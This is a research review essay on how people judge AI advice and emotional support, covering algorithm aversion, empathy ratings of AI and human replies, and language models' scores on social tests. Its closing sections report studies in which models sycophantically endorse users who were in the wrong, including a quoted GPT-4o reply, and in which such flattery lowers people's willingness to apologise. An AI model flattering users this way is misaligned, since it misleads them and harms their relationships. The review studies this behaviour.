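Bigman and Gray examined the moral objection in nine studies, all using hypothetical decisions about life and death or a prisoner's release. Participants read that a human or a machine would make the decision, or had already made it, and rated how acceptable this was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
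| Granting parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the surgery and drone cases, the human and the machine made the same choice with the same result. Participants still found the machine less acceptable, even when the child recovered. A worse outcome can't explain this, though participants may have thought the machine had been lucky.

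Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion partly to machines' lack of a full mind. They used mediation analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how much of the gap in acceptability goes along with differences in ratings of mind. The estimates varied with whether the text participants read mentioned compassion. In three studies, it stated that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion". Calculated from the published coefficients, lower perceived experience accounted for 0.7 to 0.9 points of the gap in those studies, and lower perceived agency for 0.2 to 0.5. In three others, the text left compassion out, and experience accounted for only 0.2 to 0.5 points and agency for 0.4 to 0.8. In the case of the child who recovered, the contribution of experience could have been due to chance. So when participants weren't reminded that machines don't feel, doubts about the machine's thinking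 accounted for at least as much of the gap as doubts about its feelings. Mediation analysis can't establish what causes what, since someone who dislikes the idea of a computer deciding on parole may rate its mind lower for that reason.

Doubts about machines' agency may be connected with accountability. In Gray and colleagues' surveys, characters with more agency seemed to deserve more punishment if they caused a death (a correlation of 0.82), while experience made little difference (0.22). A machine with limited agency is therefore a poor candidate for blame, and people may not want decisions made by something they can't blame. This explanation is plausible, but Bigman and Gray's studies didn't test it because they didn't vary whether anyone would answer for the decision.

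People object much less when the machine only advises. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide on the child's surgery. Four chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor after a recommendation from the computer. Longoni and colleagues also found that resistance to medical AI disappeared when it supported a human's decision rather than replacing it. Dana is in the doctor's position. The chatbot can interpret the message, but she decides whether to apologise, so an aversion to machines making decisions gives her little reason not to ask it.

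People may distrust a machine's moral advice partly because of the reasoning they expect from it, whatever they think of its capacity to care. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four preregistered studies by Myers and Everett, published in 2025, with a total of 2,604 participants. People distrusted AI advisers on moral questions, especially those that gave utilitarian advice, which aims for the greatest total benefit even if someone suffers. They also expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones. This is close to uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine will overlook what makes a person different, since an adviser that adds up benefits across people may seem to treat them as interchangeable.

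### What humanlike cues change

If people avoid machines because machines lack a humanlike mind, then making a machine seem more human should make people more willing to use it. Waytz and Norton found some support for this. They showed 153 people pictures of two robot faces, one with wide eyes and a small chin, which most participants thought more capable of feeling. For jobs such as therapist or preschool teacher, 59% preferred this robot. With a different pair of robots and 167 people, 86% preferred the more emotional-looking one for such jobs, although 57% of the group found it creepier. But participants had to choose one of the robots, so the results show only which robot people considered more suitable. Most of them might have rejected both if a human had been available.

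Bigman and Gray tested whether people would be more willing to let a machine make a decision if it seemed to have feelings. They played 240 people a recording of the surgery computer, which either said in a flat voice that it had no emotions or said expressively that it did. The expressive version raised ratings of the computer's capacity to feel from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5. Acceptance of the computer making the decision rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that an emotional computer unsettles people, which cancelled out any benefit. A simpler explanation is that participants didn't believe the computer had feelings. Even the expressive version was rated about half as capable of feeling as the human doctor in the other surgery studies, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a machine they thought could feel.

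In *Mind-Reading Machines*, Grundke, Stein and Appel (2022) tested how eerie people find machines that detect thoughts or feelings. They gave 335 people a description of an imaginary robot called Ellix. The robot could tell what people were thinking in one version, could tell what they were feeling in another, and was just a useful machine with a lot of sensors in the third. Participants rated its eeriness from 1 to 7. The thought-reading robot averaged 4.01, the emotion-reading robot 3.37 and the plain one 3.50. In a second experiment with 536 people, participants again rated the thought-reading robot eerier than the emotion-reading one, at 4.08 and 3.38.

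The small difference between the emotion-reader and the plain robot is evidence against the idea that people are disturbed by machines that read emotions. Grundke and colleagues suggest that people are used to others noticing their feelings and have learned to control what they show. But social skill in a machine isn't always welcome. In an earlier study by Kang and Sundar, which Grundke and colleagues cite, people rated a robot more negatively when it correctly understood sarcasm than when it missed it. Eeriness is also different from distrust, since Dana could find it creepy that a program picks up on her colleague's anger and still be convinced that it is right.

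In another experiment, a humanlike appearance changed what people said about a machine but not how they responded to it. Abubshait and Wiese (2017), in *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine*, showed 63 students a mostly human or mostly robot face that glanced left or right just before a letter appeared on one side of the screen. For some students, the glance predicted the letter's position 80% of the time, and for others 50%, which is no better than chance. Before the task, the students rated the human face much higher for having a mind (6.18 out of 8, compared with 3.14), but they followed its gaze no more closely. The face's reliability did affect their responses. With a reliable face, they were 26 milliseconds faster when the letter appeared where the face had looked than when it appeared on the other side, compared with 15 milliseconds faster with a random one. Following a glance is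 close to a reflex, so the result may not apply to considered advice.

Reliability also mattered in *Human or Machine?*, Morgan Bailey's doctoral research (2025). Participants led a team with one human and one AI teammate, and had to work out where each of 30 Google Earth pictures came from. Bailey had scripted both teammates. The AI was either a warm, enthusiastic character called Pixie or a plain technical system, and it was right either 90% or 60% of the time. The human was right 30% of the time. Participants saw the correct answer after each picture, so they could learn whom to believe.

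Humanlike design could increase trust in this experiment, but the effect depended on the AI's reliability, and Bailey warns that humanlike cues can lead people to trust an unreliable system too much. The experiment had only 44 participants, 11 for each version of the AI, which was too few to determine how humanlike design and reliability combine. The main measure of trust was also a rating, for which participants marked on a line whether the human or the AI had influenced them more. In a second experiment, an AI that used emojis could create a sense of social connection and trust, but this effect also varied with the AI's reliability.

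Bailey's third experiment examined appropriate and inappropriate social behaviour. An AI could gain trust by adapting to people's social expectations, but misjudging them had a larger effect and could cause mistrust and worse performance. Adding social behaviour to a machine is therefore a risk, since a plain system at least won't make an inappropriate joke. "Humanlike" is also too broad a category for predicting trust, because humans misjudge social expectations too.

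The best evidence on how people respond to a warm chatbot comes from *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). In the study, 199 people received six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil, along with answers from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some participants saw neutral answers, while the others saw the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

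Warmth did not change whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking was mostly habit, as 82 participants consulted ordinary websites on every question and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, although Yazan and colleagues measured this trust after the task, so the task may have influenced it. But when the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with it. The estimated effect for correct answers was almost as large but fell just short of statistical significance, so warmth may have increased agreement in general, not just with mistakes.

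This is a real change in behaviour, but counting plant species doesn't require feelings, so the result doesn't support the idea that people want feeling in a helper because the task needs it. A friendly tone may make disagreement feel rude, or make the chatbot sound more confident. The result also seems to conflict with Scott-Sharoni's trivia experiment, in which people changed their answers less for agents they found more humanlike. But those participants had already committed to an answer, while Yazan and colleagues' participants saw the chatbot's answer along with the question. Warmth may be more persuasive to people who don't yet have an answer to defend.

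### When people know how well the machine performs

People could also prefer humans for social tasks just because they expect machines to make more mistakes. Bigman and Gray tested this by telling 201 people how often a doctor and a computer succeeded, then asking which should make a decision about surgery. Only 7% chose the computer when both succeeded 75% of the time, so expected mistakes can't be the whole explanation. But 72% chose the computer when it succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%.

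A higher success rate made the computer more acceptable only when the gain was easy to see. In a separate study, 482 people read about only one decision-maker and were told that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. They found a computer with a 95% success rate no more acceptable than one with a 75% rate. Most people who use a chatbot for social advice have even less information, because neither the chatbot nor the friend comes with a success rate for reading colleagues.

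The same argument arose over medical AI. Critics reanalysed Longoni and colleagues' data and found that people clearly preferred the AI when they knew it outperformed the human. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They see resistance as one consideration that people weigh against others, such as cost and performance.

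Of these explanations, uniqueness neglect has the most direct support, because Longoni and colleagues made the resistance disappear by changing how they described the care, and some of their participants faced real choices. Applying it to quarrels and curt emails is an extrapolation from medicine. The evidence that people want a social helper to have feelings comes from imaginary robots and job descriptions, and attempts to add feeling have mostly changed how people rate the machine. The aversion to machines making moral decisions is large and appeared in every domain Bigman and Gray tested, but that evidence also comes from imagined scenarios, nearly all far graver than anything Dana would ask a chatbot about.

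## Emotional support: AI replies rated higher, human replies chosen more

A machine's lack of feeling ought to count against it most when the task is comforting someone. Much of the evidence on this is about imaginary robots, but researchers can now show people real replies from a language model and from a human. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, describes "two dueling effects and a paradox": people rate AI's words as more empathic than human words, they rate words as less empathic if they think AI wrote them, and they still tend to prefer human empathy.

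These findings answer different questions, so they needn't conflict. Suppose Dana describes her quarrel to a friend and to a chatbot. She might prefer the chatbot's reply if she didn't know who wrote each one, find the same reply hollow once she knew its source, and turn to her friend next time.

### Replies with the source hidden

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with a written reply from a person and one from GPT-4. They rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5 and picked the better one.

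In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' first experiment, 54 participants rated replies without knowing who had written them. The AI replies averaged 4.08 and the human replies 3.50. The human writers were five people chosen from a group of ten because their replies were the most compassionate. With the source hidden, the AI replies scored 0.65 points higher than those of the selected laypeople in the second experiment, and 0.83 points higher than those of five Toronto crisis line volunteers in the third. The AI's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

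The comparison with experts is weaker than it looks because the volunteers are trained for telephone calls, where they can ask questions and use their voice, but here they wrote one reply to a paragraph. Raters found their replies no more compassionate than those of the selected laypeople. The raters were also bystanders, and the replies they rated highly may not comfort the person who had the bad day.

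In the fourth experiment, 58 participants, who knew the source of each reply, also rated how understanding, validating and caring it was. The AI's replies scored higher than the crisis volunteers' on all three. The gap was largest for caring (3.24 to 2.69), a quality people think machines lack.

### The same reply under a different label

In the second and third experiments, Ovsyannikova and colleagues told about half the participants who had written each reply. Knowing the source cut the AI's lead by a little more than half, from 0.65 to 0.27 over the laypeople and from 0.83 to 0.38 over the crisis volunteers.

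Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, tested the effects of a reply's real author and its stated author separately. Participants recorded a description of a complicated situation in their lives. Each then received a reply from another person or from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. The reply was labeled as human or AI, and the label was true for some participants and false for others. The researchers kept the replies to similar lengths so that the AI replies couldn't be rated higher just for being longer.

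The figures below come from *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a statistics course page that reruns the analysis on the public data from 455 participants. Ratings ran from 1 to 7. The last column, calculated from the other two, compares correctly labelled AI replies with correctly labelled human ones.

| Rating | Effect of AI writing the reply | Effect of an AI label | AI's lead with honest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
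| Felt heard | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.11 |
| Reply was accurate | +0.69 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
| Responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 | +0.02 |
| Connection to responder | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.29 |

The AI's better writing made people feel more heard, but labeling a reply as AI-written made them feel less heard, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The label lowered ratings by about the same amount whether an AI or a human had actually written the reply, so the two effects can be added. It reduced people's sense of connection the most and their view of the reply's accuracy the least. People seem willing to believe that a machine understood what they said, but not that it formed a bond with them.

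In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a human had. People who believed this found the replies more empathic and supportive. They rated the replies lower if they suspected the supposed human had used AI, although nobody had suggested it.

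*It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the label made almost no difference to replies that focused on understanding the person's emotions, but it mattered for replies that focused on sharing those emotions or caring about the person. This fits research on mind perception, which finds that people credit machines with some ability to think but almost none to feel.

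The label effect isn't necessarily a bias, because whether some of the words are true depends on who wrote them. "That sounds exhausting" works from any source, but "I know how you feel" is false if a chatbot wrote it, so a reader who discounts that claim isn't making a mistake. In Nautilus' *Your Chatbot Friend Is Only Pretending to Like You*, Anat Perry, one of the researchers on Rubin's team, says that a chatbot that claims to feel someone's pain is "just faking it".

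The penalty also applies to medical advice, and to replies that come only partly from AI. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that people found advice less empathic when it was labelled as coming from AI (0.27 standard deviations below the human label) or from a human and AI together (0.26 below). If this holds for emotional support, telling a friend that a chatbot polished your message may make it seem less empathic by about as much as saying the chatbot wrote it.

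A label can also change how people behave. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 university students exchange answers to set questions with a partner. The researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance, using answers from either real students or fictional students invented by an AI. When participants believed the partner was human, they felt closer to the fictional students than to the real ones on personal topics, apparently because the fictional students' answers contained more personal disclosure. When participants believed the partner was an AI, they felt less close and wrote shorter answers. In a real conversation, shorter answers would give the helper less to respond to, so the label could make the support itself worse.

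### Choosing between a human and an AI

Most of these experiments didn't let people choose who would reply. The four studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) did, without deceiving participants about the source of the replies.

In Study 1, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations. In one, they arrive to tell their father how much they care about him and find that he has died in his sleep. After each situation, participants chose between two decks of cards labelled "HUMAN" and "AI", then read a reply from the source they had chosen. Five undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies, and ChatGPT had written the AI replies. Participants rated each reply on qualities such as how empathic it was and whether it made them feel cared for.

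Study 2 repeated this with 196 students. Study 3, with 195 students, mixed good and bad events and used stronger human replies from earlier research. Some came from crisis responders and others from laypeople whose replies had received high empathy ratings.

In Study 4, Wenger and colleagues used real situations instead of imagined ones. They asked 148 people to describe six good and bad moments from their own work, relationships and personal goals for which they would appreciate an empathic reply. For each one, participants chose whether they wanted the reply from a human or an AI, knowing that they would receive real replies to two of them. The researchers then picked one experience for which the participant had chosen a human and one for which they had chosen AI. A different online worker wrote each participant's human reply, and ChatGPT wrote the AI replies. In the second part, 140 of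 the participants returned to read and rate their replies.

| Study | Human chosen | Participants who mostly chose AI | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: imagined suffering | 57.1% | 25.0% | 0.89 |
| 2: imagined suffering, students | 57.8% | 16.3% | 0.83 |
| 3: better human replies, students | 62.1% | 11.3% | 0.18 |
| 4: participants' own experiences | 58.4% | 25.7% | 0.26 |

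AI's lead is measured on an average of six ratings in Study 1 and on empathy ratings in the other studies. Ratings of feeling heard gave almost the same results, with AI ahead by 0.84, 0.21 and 0.26 in Studies 2 to 4.

In every study, participants chose the human more often but rated the AI higher. The size of the AI's lead in ratings depended heavily on which human replies it was compared with. In the first two studies, the human replies came from research assistants who had each written 40 of them, a workload that would reduce most people's sympathy. Most of the lead disappeared in Study 3, which used selected human replies. The preference for humans was also strongest in that study, and Wenger and colleagues suggest that the better replies were the reason. If so, the quality of the replies did affect participants' choices. However, Study 3 also used different situations, which could account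 for some of these differences.

The AI's lead in Study 3, as a share of the rating scale, was also less than half what Ovsyannikova and colleagues found with labelled replies. Ovsyannikova's participants saw the two replies side by side, which makes differences easy to notice, while Wenger's read one at a time, as people normally do. The AI's replies didn't reliably score higher than good human replies on how connected participants felt to the responder or how authentic the reply seemed.

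### Perceived effort

Some critics of AI empathy argue that human empathy is valuable because it takes effort. A friend who spends part of an evening writing a long, thoughtful message shows that the recipient matters to them, while a chatbot gives up nothing to write one. On this view, people should see more effort in human replies and value them for it.

Wenger and colleagues found support for only half of this argument. Perceived effort was associated with higher ratings, more strongly for human replies. In Study 2, each extra point of perceived effort on a five-point scale was associated with empathy ratings 1.00 point higher for human replies and 0.59 points higher for AI replies. In Study 1, participants who saw relatively more effort in the human replies chose humans more often. But in all four studies, participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans, by 0.23 to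 0.78 points.

Participants may have answered as if a person had written the AI's reply, or they may not have considered that writing fluently takes an AI no effort. The link between effort and empathy is also hard to interpret, because people rated both after reading the same reply, and someone who liked a reply might have rated it higher on every measure.

A short, flat message from a human may therefore be evidence that the writer doesn't care, since the reader knows the writer could have tried harder. Readers don't think that of a chatbot. This would explain why effort matters more for human replies, and why average human replies do badly in these studies.

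### How much of a paradox is it?

Wenger and colleagues call their result the "AI empathy choice paradox". One reason to doubt the name is that the preference for humans was modest. Participants chose the human about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. People who strongly wanted to avoid AI would have chosen it far less often.

A minority of participants chose AI more often than the human, but some of them probably did so by chance. If everyone in Study 2 had chosen the human with a probability of 57.8% on each trial, about 18% would have chosen AI more often, and 16% actually did. The same calculation for Study 1 gives 19%, but the actual figure was 25%, so some people there probably did favour AI. Most participants switched back and forth between the decks, which looks more like curiosity or mild preference than a firm view about machines.

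Another problem is that participants only rated replies from the source they had just chosen. If they chose AI when they expected it to do well, its ratings would be too high. In Study 4, the comparison includes only 119 of the 140 people who returned. It leaves out those with the firmest preferences, because anyone who had chosen the same source for all six experiences received only one reply.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated the partner people preferred from the one they were assigned. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them an AI or human partner, told them which it was, and had them chat by text for five minutes. The main analysis covered 944 people.

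People who had wanted an AI were 1.22 points more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, with an AI than with a human. The AI also scored clearly higher with them on empathy, enjoyment and the wish to continue. People who had wanted a human were 0.52 points more satisfied with the AI, and the other differences could easily be chance. The word "only" in the title is therefore slightly too strong, but most of the AI's lead came from people who had wanted it. According to an automated check, the AI's replies to them were no more empathic than its replies to people who had wanted a human, so the difference came from how people received the replies.

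This makes Wenger's high ratings for AI less surprising, since they all came from people who had just chosen the AI. The human partners in Shi's experiments were also a weak comparison. They were strangers in a paid study and wrote about 15 words per message, while the AI wrote 57.

Participants in Shi and colleagues' studies also chose differently from Wenger's. Most preferred to talk to the AI (76% in an initial survey, and 70% and 63% in the two experiments). They expected a human to be more supportive than the AI, by 0.79 points out of 7, but also more judgmental, by 1.32. In Wenger's deck task, nobody learned anything about the participants, so they had no judgment to fear. In Study 4, a stranger did read their story, but sent back only one message, which is less exposing than a live conversation. Dana might welcome a kind note from a stranger but not want to explain to one, in real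 time, how she had upset her colleague.

Beliefs about each source explain much of the supposed paradox. People choose a source before they see its reply, and their expectations can be wrong. In Shi's experiments, participants who had wanted a human and got one received 0.69 points less emotional support than they had expected. Participants who talked to the AI found it 1.07 points more supportive than they had expected. Wenger's participants could have learned the same thing over their 16 or 20 trials, but an average across all the trials can't show whether they chose AI more often as they went along.

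Some people want a human even when they don't expect a better-written reply. Rubin and colleagues offered participants an immediate AI response or a human one after a delay, and many chose to wait. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier account of the research, reports that some were willing to wait up to two years, in some cases just for a human to read about their experience. The length of the wait didn't affect how many people chose the human. This suggests that some were expressing a principle, since people who wanted comfort for a current problem would be less likely to accept a longer wait. Still, a chatbot can't give people what they want if they want another human to know what happened to them.

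### Repeated use and support from friends

The human in nearly all of these experiments was a stranger, but people usually discuss their troubles with someone they know. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate the kinds of support they would want, either from someone close to them or from an AI. People wanted much more emotional support from someone close than from an AI (a difference of 0.77 standard deviations), and more recognition of their strengths (0.64). They wanted practical advice and new perspectives equally from both.

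Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which they asked 981 people whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. The "human" option could mean anyone, and participants could pick more than one option. At the start, 82.1% picked a human and 25.4% a chatbot. People who would rather confide in an AI than in a stranger may still prefer to confide in a friend.

Participants then used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Afterwards, 76.5% picked a human and 31.9% a chatbot. Among those asked to discuss personal topics, the share picking a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%, and the share picking a chatbot rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. Among those who discussed impersonal topics, neither share changed much. This suggests that confiding in the chatbot, rather than merely getting used to it, shifted preferences. But not all of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished the study,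 and those who disliked the daily chats were probably more likely to drop out. The study also recorded only whom people said they would turn to, not whom they actually turned to.

The chatbot's manner affects this shift. Ibrahim and colleagues had participants discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with one of several AIs, including a sycophantic one that actively supported whatever view the user held and a neutral one. By the end, people still preferred to get advice from close friends and family over the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The change was associated with feeling understood, not with feeling more certain. In a separate experiment, one conversation with the sycophantic AI made people expect that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take slightly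 more effort.

Talking to a human can also change people's preferences. Shi and colleagues emphasise that after a five-minute chat, 70.1% of people who had talked to an AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. But based on the group sizes, 68% of the AI group had wanted an AI to begin with, so the share choosing AI barely changed. In the human group, it fell from 62% to 45.5%. Most of the shift came from people who had talked to a stranger and found them much less judgmental than they had feared, even though the strangers' support was rated no higher than the AI's.

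UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a similar split in a two-week trial with 296 first-year students. The chatbot expressed more empathy than human partners, but only the students who texted another student became less lonely. They were also the most likely to continue after the study ended. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the research, thinks the chatbot's users may have missed the chance to give support as well as receive it.

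## How well AI performs on social tasks

People who prefer a human for social tasks are too cautious only if machines do those tasks well. If Dana's friend understands curt messages better than a chatbot does, Dana is right to ask her friend. Blind ratings of comforting replies can't show how well machines do these tasks, because a reply can be pleasant to read and still misjudge the situation. Researchers have therefore given language models the tests that psychologists use to measure social and emotional skill in people.

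### Tests of emotional and social judgement

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five emotional intelligence tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Other questions ask how to handle an emotion. Each model took each test ten times, and the researchers compared the results with published scores from 112 to 200 people per test, mostly students. In another part of the project, they gave the tests to 467 people in Britain and the United States.

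| Test | Models | Published human scores | Newer human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what someone feels | 78% | 60% | 63% (short version) |
| Choosing the best action in an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% | 69% (short version) |
| Identifying mixed emotions | 85% | 67% | 68% |
| Handling one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| Handling other people's emotions at work | 75% | 45% | 54% |

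The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the published samples and 62% for people in the newer ones. Some questions may have been in the models' training data, since the full question lists for three of the tests are online. But the models did best on the test of handling one's own emotions, and its questions are under copyright, so memorised answers probably don't explain the whole lead.

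*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using a test with an unpublished answer key. The test describes 12 difficult situations in a team, and the test-taker picks the best and worst of four possible actions in each. Scores range from −24 to 24. The human comparison group was strong: 276 applicants for pilot training, who averaged 14.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, two other chatbots also beat the applicants, and ChatGPT and Gemini roughly matched them.

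In one of the 12 situations, however, 59% of the applicants found the best action, but none of the five chatbots found it in any of their ten attempts. The six models that Schlegel and colleagues tested also agreed closely with one another. A second chatbot asked to check the first may therefore repeat its mistake.

AI's lead over people is smaller in a newer, broader test. For *NICE*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote 137 questions set in everyday Chinese life, in which test-takers rank three responses from best to worst. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got the full ranking right 75.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.4% for 14 Chinese adults. The human sample is small, but the result suggests that the models' success isn't limited to Western manners. Both the models and the people did worst on communication.

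Models are worse at identifying emotions that people hide. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in English and Chinese. In English, GPT-5 identified 60% of openly expressed emotions but 32% of hidden ones, and the best model for hidden emotions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 38%. The best score in Chinese was 58%. In one question, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without suggesting improvements, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that the colleague felt aggrieved, but the answer key lists aversion or dissatisfaction.

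That reply is much like the message Dana received. People also find restrained anger hard to recognise, so the low scores don't prove that her friend would do better. But the friend has met the colleague, while the chatbot has only what Dana types.

### Faces, gestures and voices

GPT-4o scores well above the average person on the eyes test. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025) ran the model 100 times on each of two versions of the test and compared its scores with existing data from people. GPT-4o scored 90% on the original version, while 17,680 people averaged 71%. On a newer version with more racially diverse faces, it scored 83%, while 9,295 people averaged 62%.

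The result reversed when Akben and colleagues pooled answers by taking the most common choice in groups of 5 to 90. Groups of people reached an estimated 99.8% on the original test, and groups of GPT-4o runs reached 95.9%. People's mistakes vary, so they tend to cancel out in a group. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2026) found that GPT-4o's errors were highly consistent from one trial to the next, so pooling doesn't cancel them out in the same way. The near-perfect human score is also partly due to how the test is scored, because the answer key is itself a group judgement.

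People agree even less about finer distinctions. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) used 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had each rated for 40 emotions. For one portrait, one expert gave relief the highest possible rating and two saw none. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, pairs of experts averaged 0.20 across all 40 emotions and 0.47 on the five they agreed about most.

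Hallmen and colleagues compared 11 models with the individual experts on those five emotions. When the models wrote out their ratings, they averaged 0.43, slightly below a second expert. When the researchers asked about one emotion at a time and measured the probability each model gave to "yes", the average rose to 0.55, and every model scored higher than the second expert. Chatbot users see written answers, not probabilities, so the lower figure is closer to what they get. About half of the improvement came from asking about one emotion at a time, which anyone can do.

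None of these scores shows that a model knows what someone feels. The generated portraits don't show a real person's feelings, and the experts rated only how the expressions looked. A model can also pick up human prejudices about faces. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that in 88% of trials, GPT-4o chose the face that people would be expected to find more competent, although a face may not reveal competence.

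Models do less well at recognising emotions from body movement. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026) compared three of Google's Gemini models with people. The best model recognised 71% of emotions from gestures, while people recognised 77%. From tone of voice, the model recognised 47% and people 45%. The gap in gestures came entirely from negative emotions, where the model scored 59% and people 77%. None of the models recognised a gesture of hurt, which is a serious weakness because people might consult them about whether they have upset somebody.

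These Gemini models are no longer new, but other work on video has had similar results. In *Chehre* (2026), even the best model had low accuracy at naming the main expression in 2,111 videos. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) attributes such failures partly to training data, which leads models to mistake rare emotions for common ones, and partly to the models' poor ability to track the order of images.

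### What tests leave out

The correct answer to a social question is often debatable. One question in Schlegel and colleagues' study concerns a colleague who has just lost his job and starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker's meeting. The options include listening until he calms down, cancelling the meeting to have coffee with him, and promising to talk later in the week. The correct answer is based on a theory of conflict management, but a decent person could defend at least two of the options, and the right one in real life would depend on the colleague and the meeting.

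Tests also supply a short list of answers and a neutral account of what happened. Dana's chatbot would have to interpret the situation itself, using only her version of events. If she leaves out that she ignored her colleague's advice twice last week, the chatbot's interpretation will not account for it, however emotionally intelligent the chatbot is.

Choosing good answers and holding a good conversation are also different skills. Lv and colleagues also had the models compete in pairs at emotional dialogue. GPT-5 was near the top on questions with right answers but came eighth of nine in English conversation and last in Chinese. Kimi K2, which had one of the lower test scores, came first in English. In one case, a woman had prepared an anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and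 a list of solutions. These might have helped her later, but they were a poor response to someone who was hurt.

### Advice that takes the user's side

A bigger worry about advice is sycophancy, or flattering agreement with the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

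The Decoder describes one example in which somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable", and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The 51% figure includes honest disagreement and mistakes as well as flattery, because the forum had blamed every poster and a model could only err by being too lenient. But the models also endorsed people's actions much more often than humans did on a separate set of 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, which suggests a real tendency to agree.

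Cheng and colleagues then tested how such advice affects people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had blamed the person in their position, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either flattering or critical. Participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

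| Experiment | Effect of flattery on feeling right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's stated source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice. This may be partly because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

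People trusted the flattering adviser more. In the live chats, participants rated it 0.43 points higher for competence and 0.45 higher for integrity, and were more willing to return to it. In the experiment on stated source, participants trusted the same reply more when they thought a human had written it, by 0.56 points for competence and 1.09 for integrity. But the stated source made no detectable difference to how far flattery changed their view of the conflict.

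These experiments have limits. They had no neutral adviser, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people feel worse about themselves. A neutral condition is hard to create, because Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, and a participant who was in the right had less reason to apologise. The study also measured intentions straight after the advice, not what happened to the relationships, and the models date from the time of GPT-4o. Strangers on Reddit are also a tough comparison, since Dana's friend may take her side as readily as a chatbot would, though the friend might also remember the last time Dana fell out with somebody.

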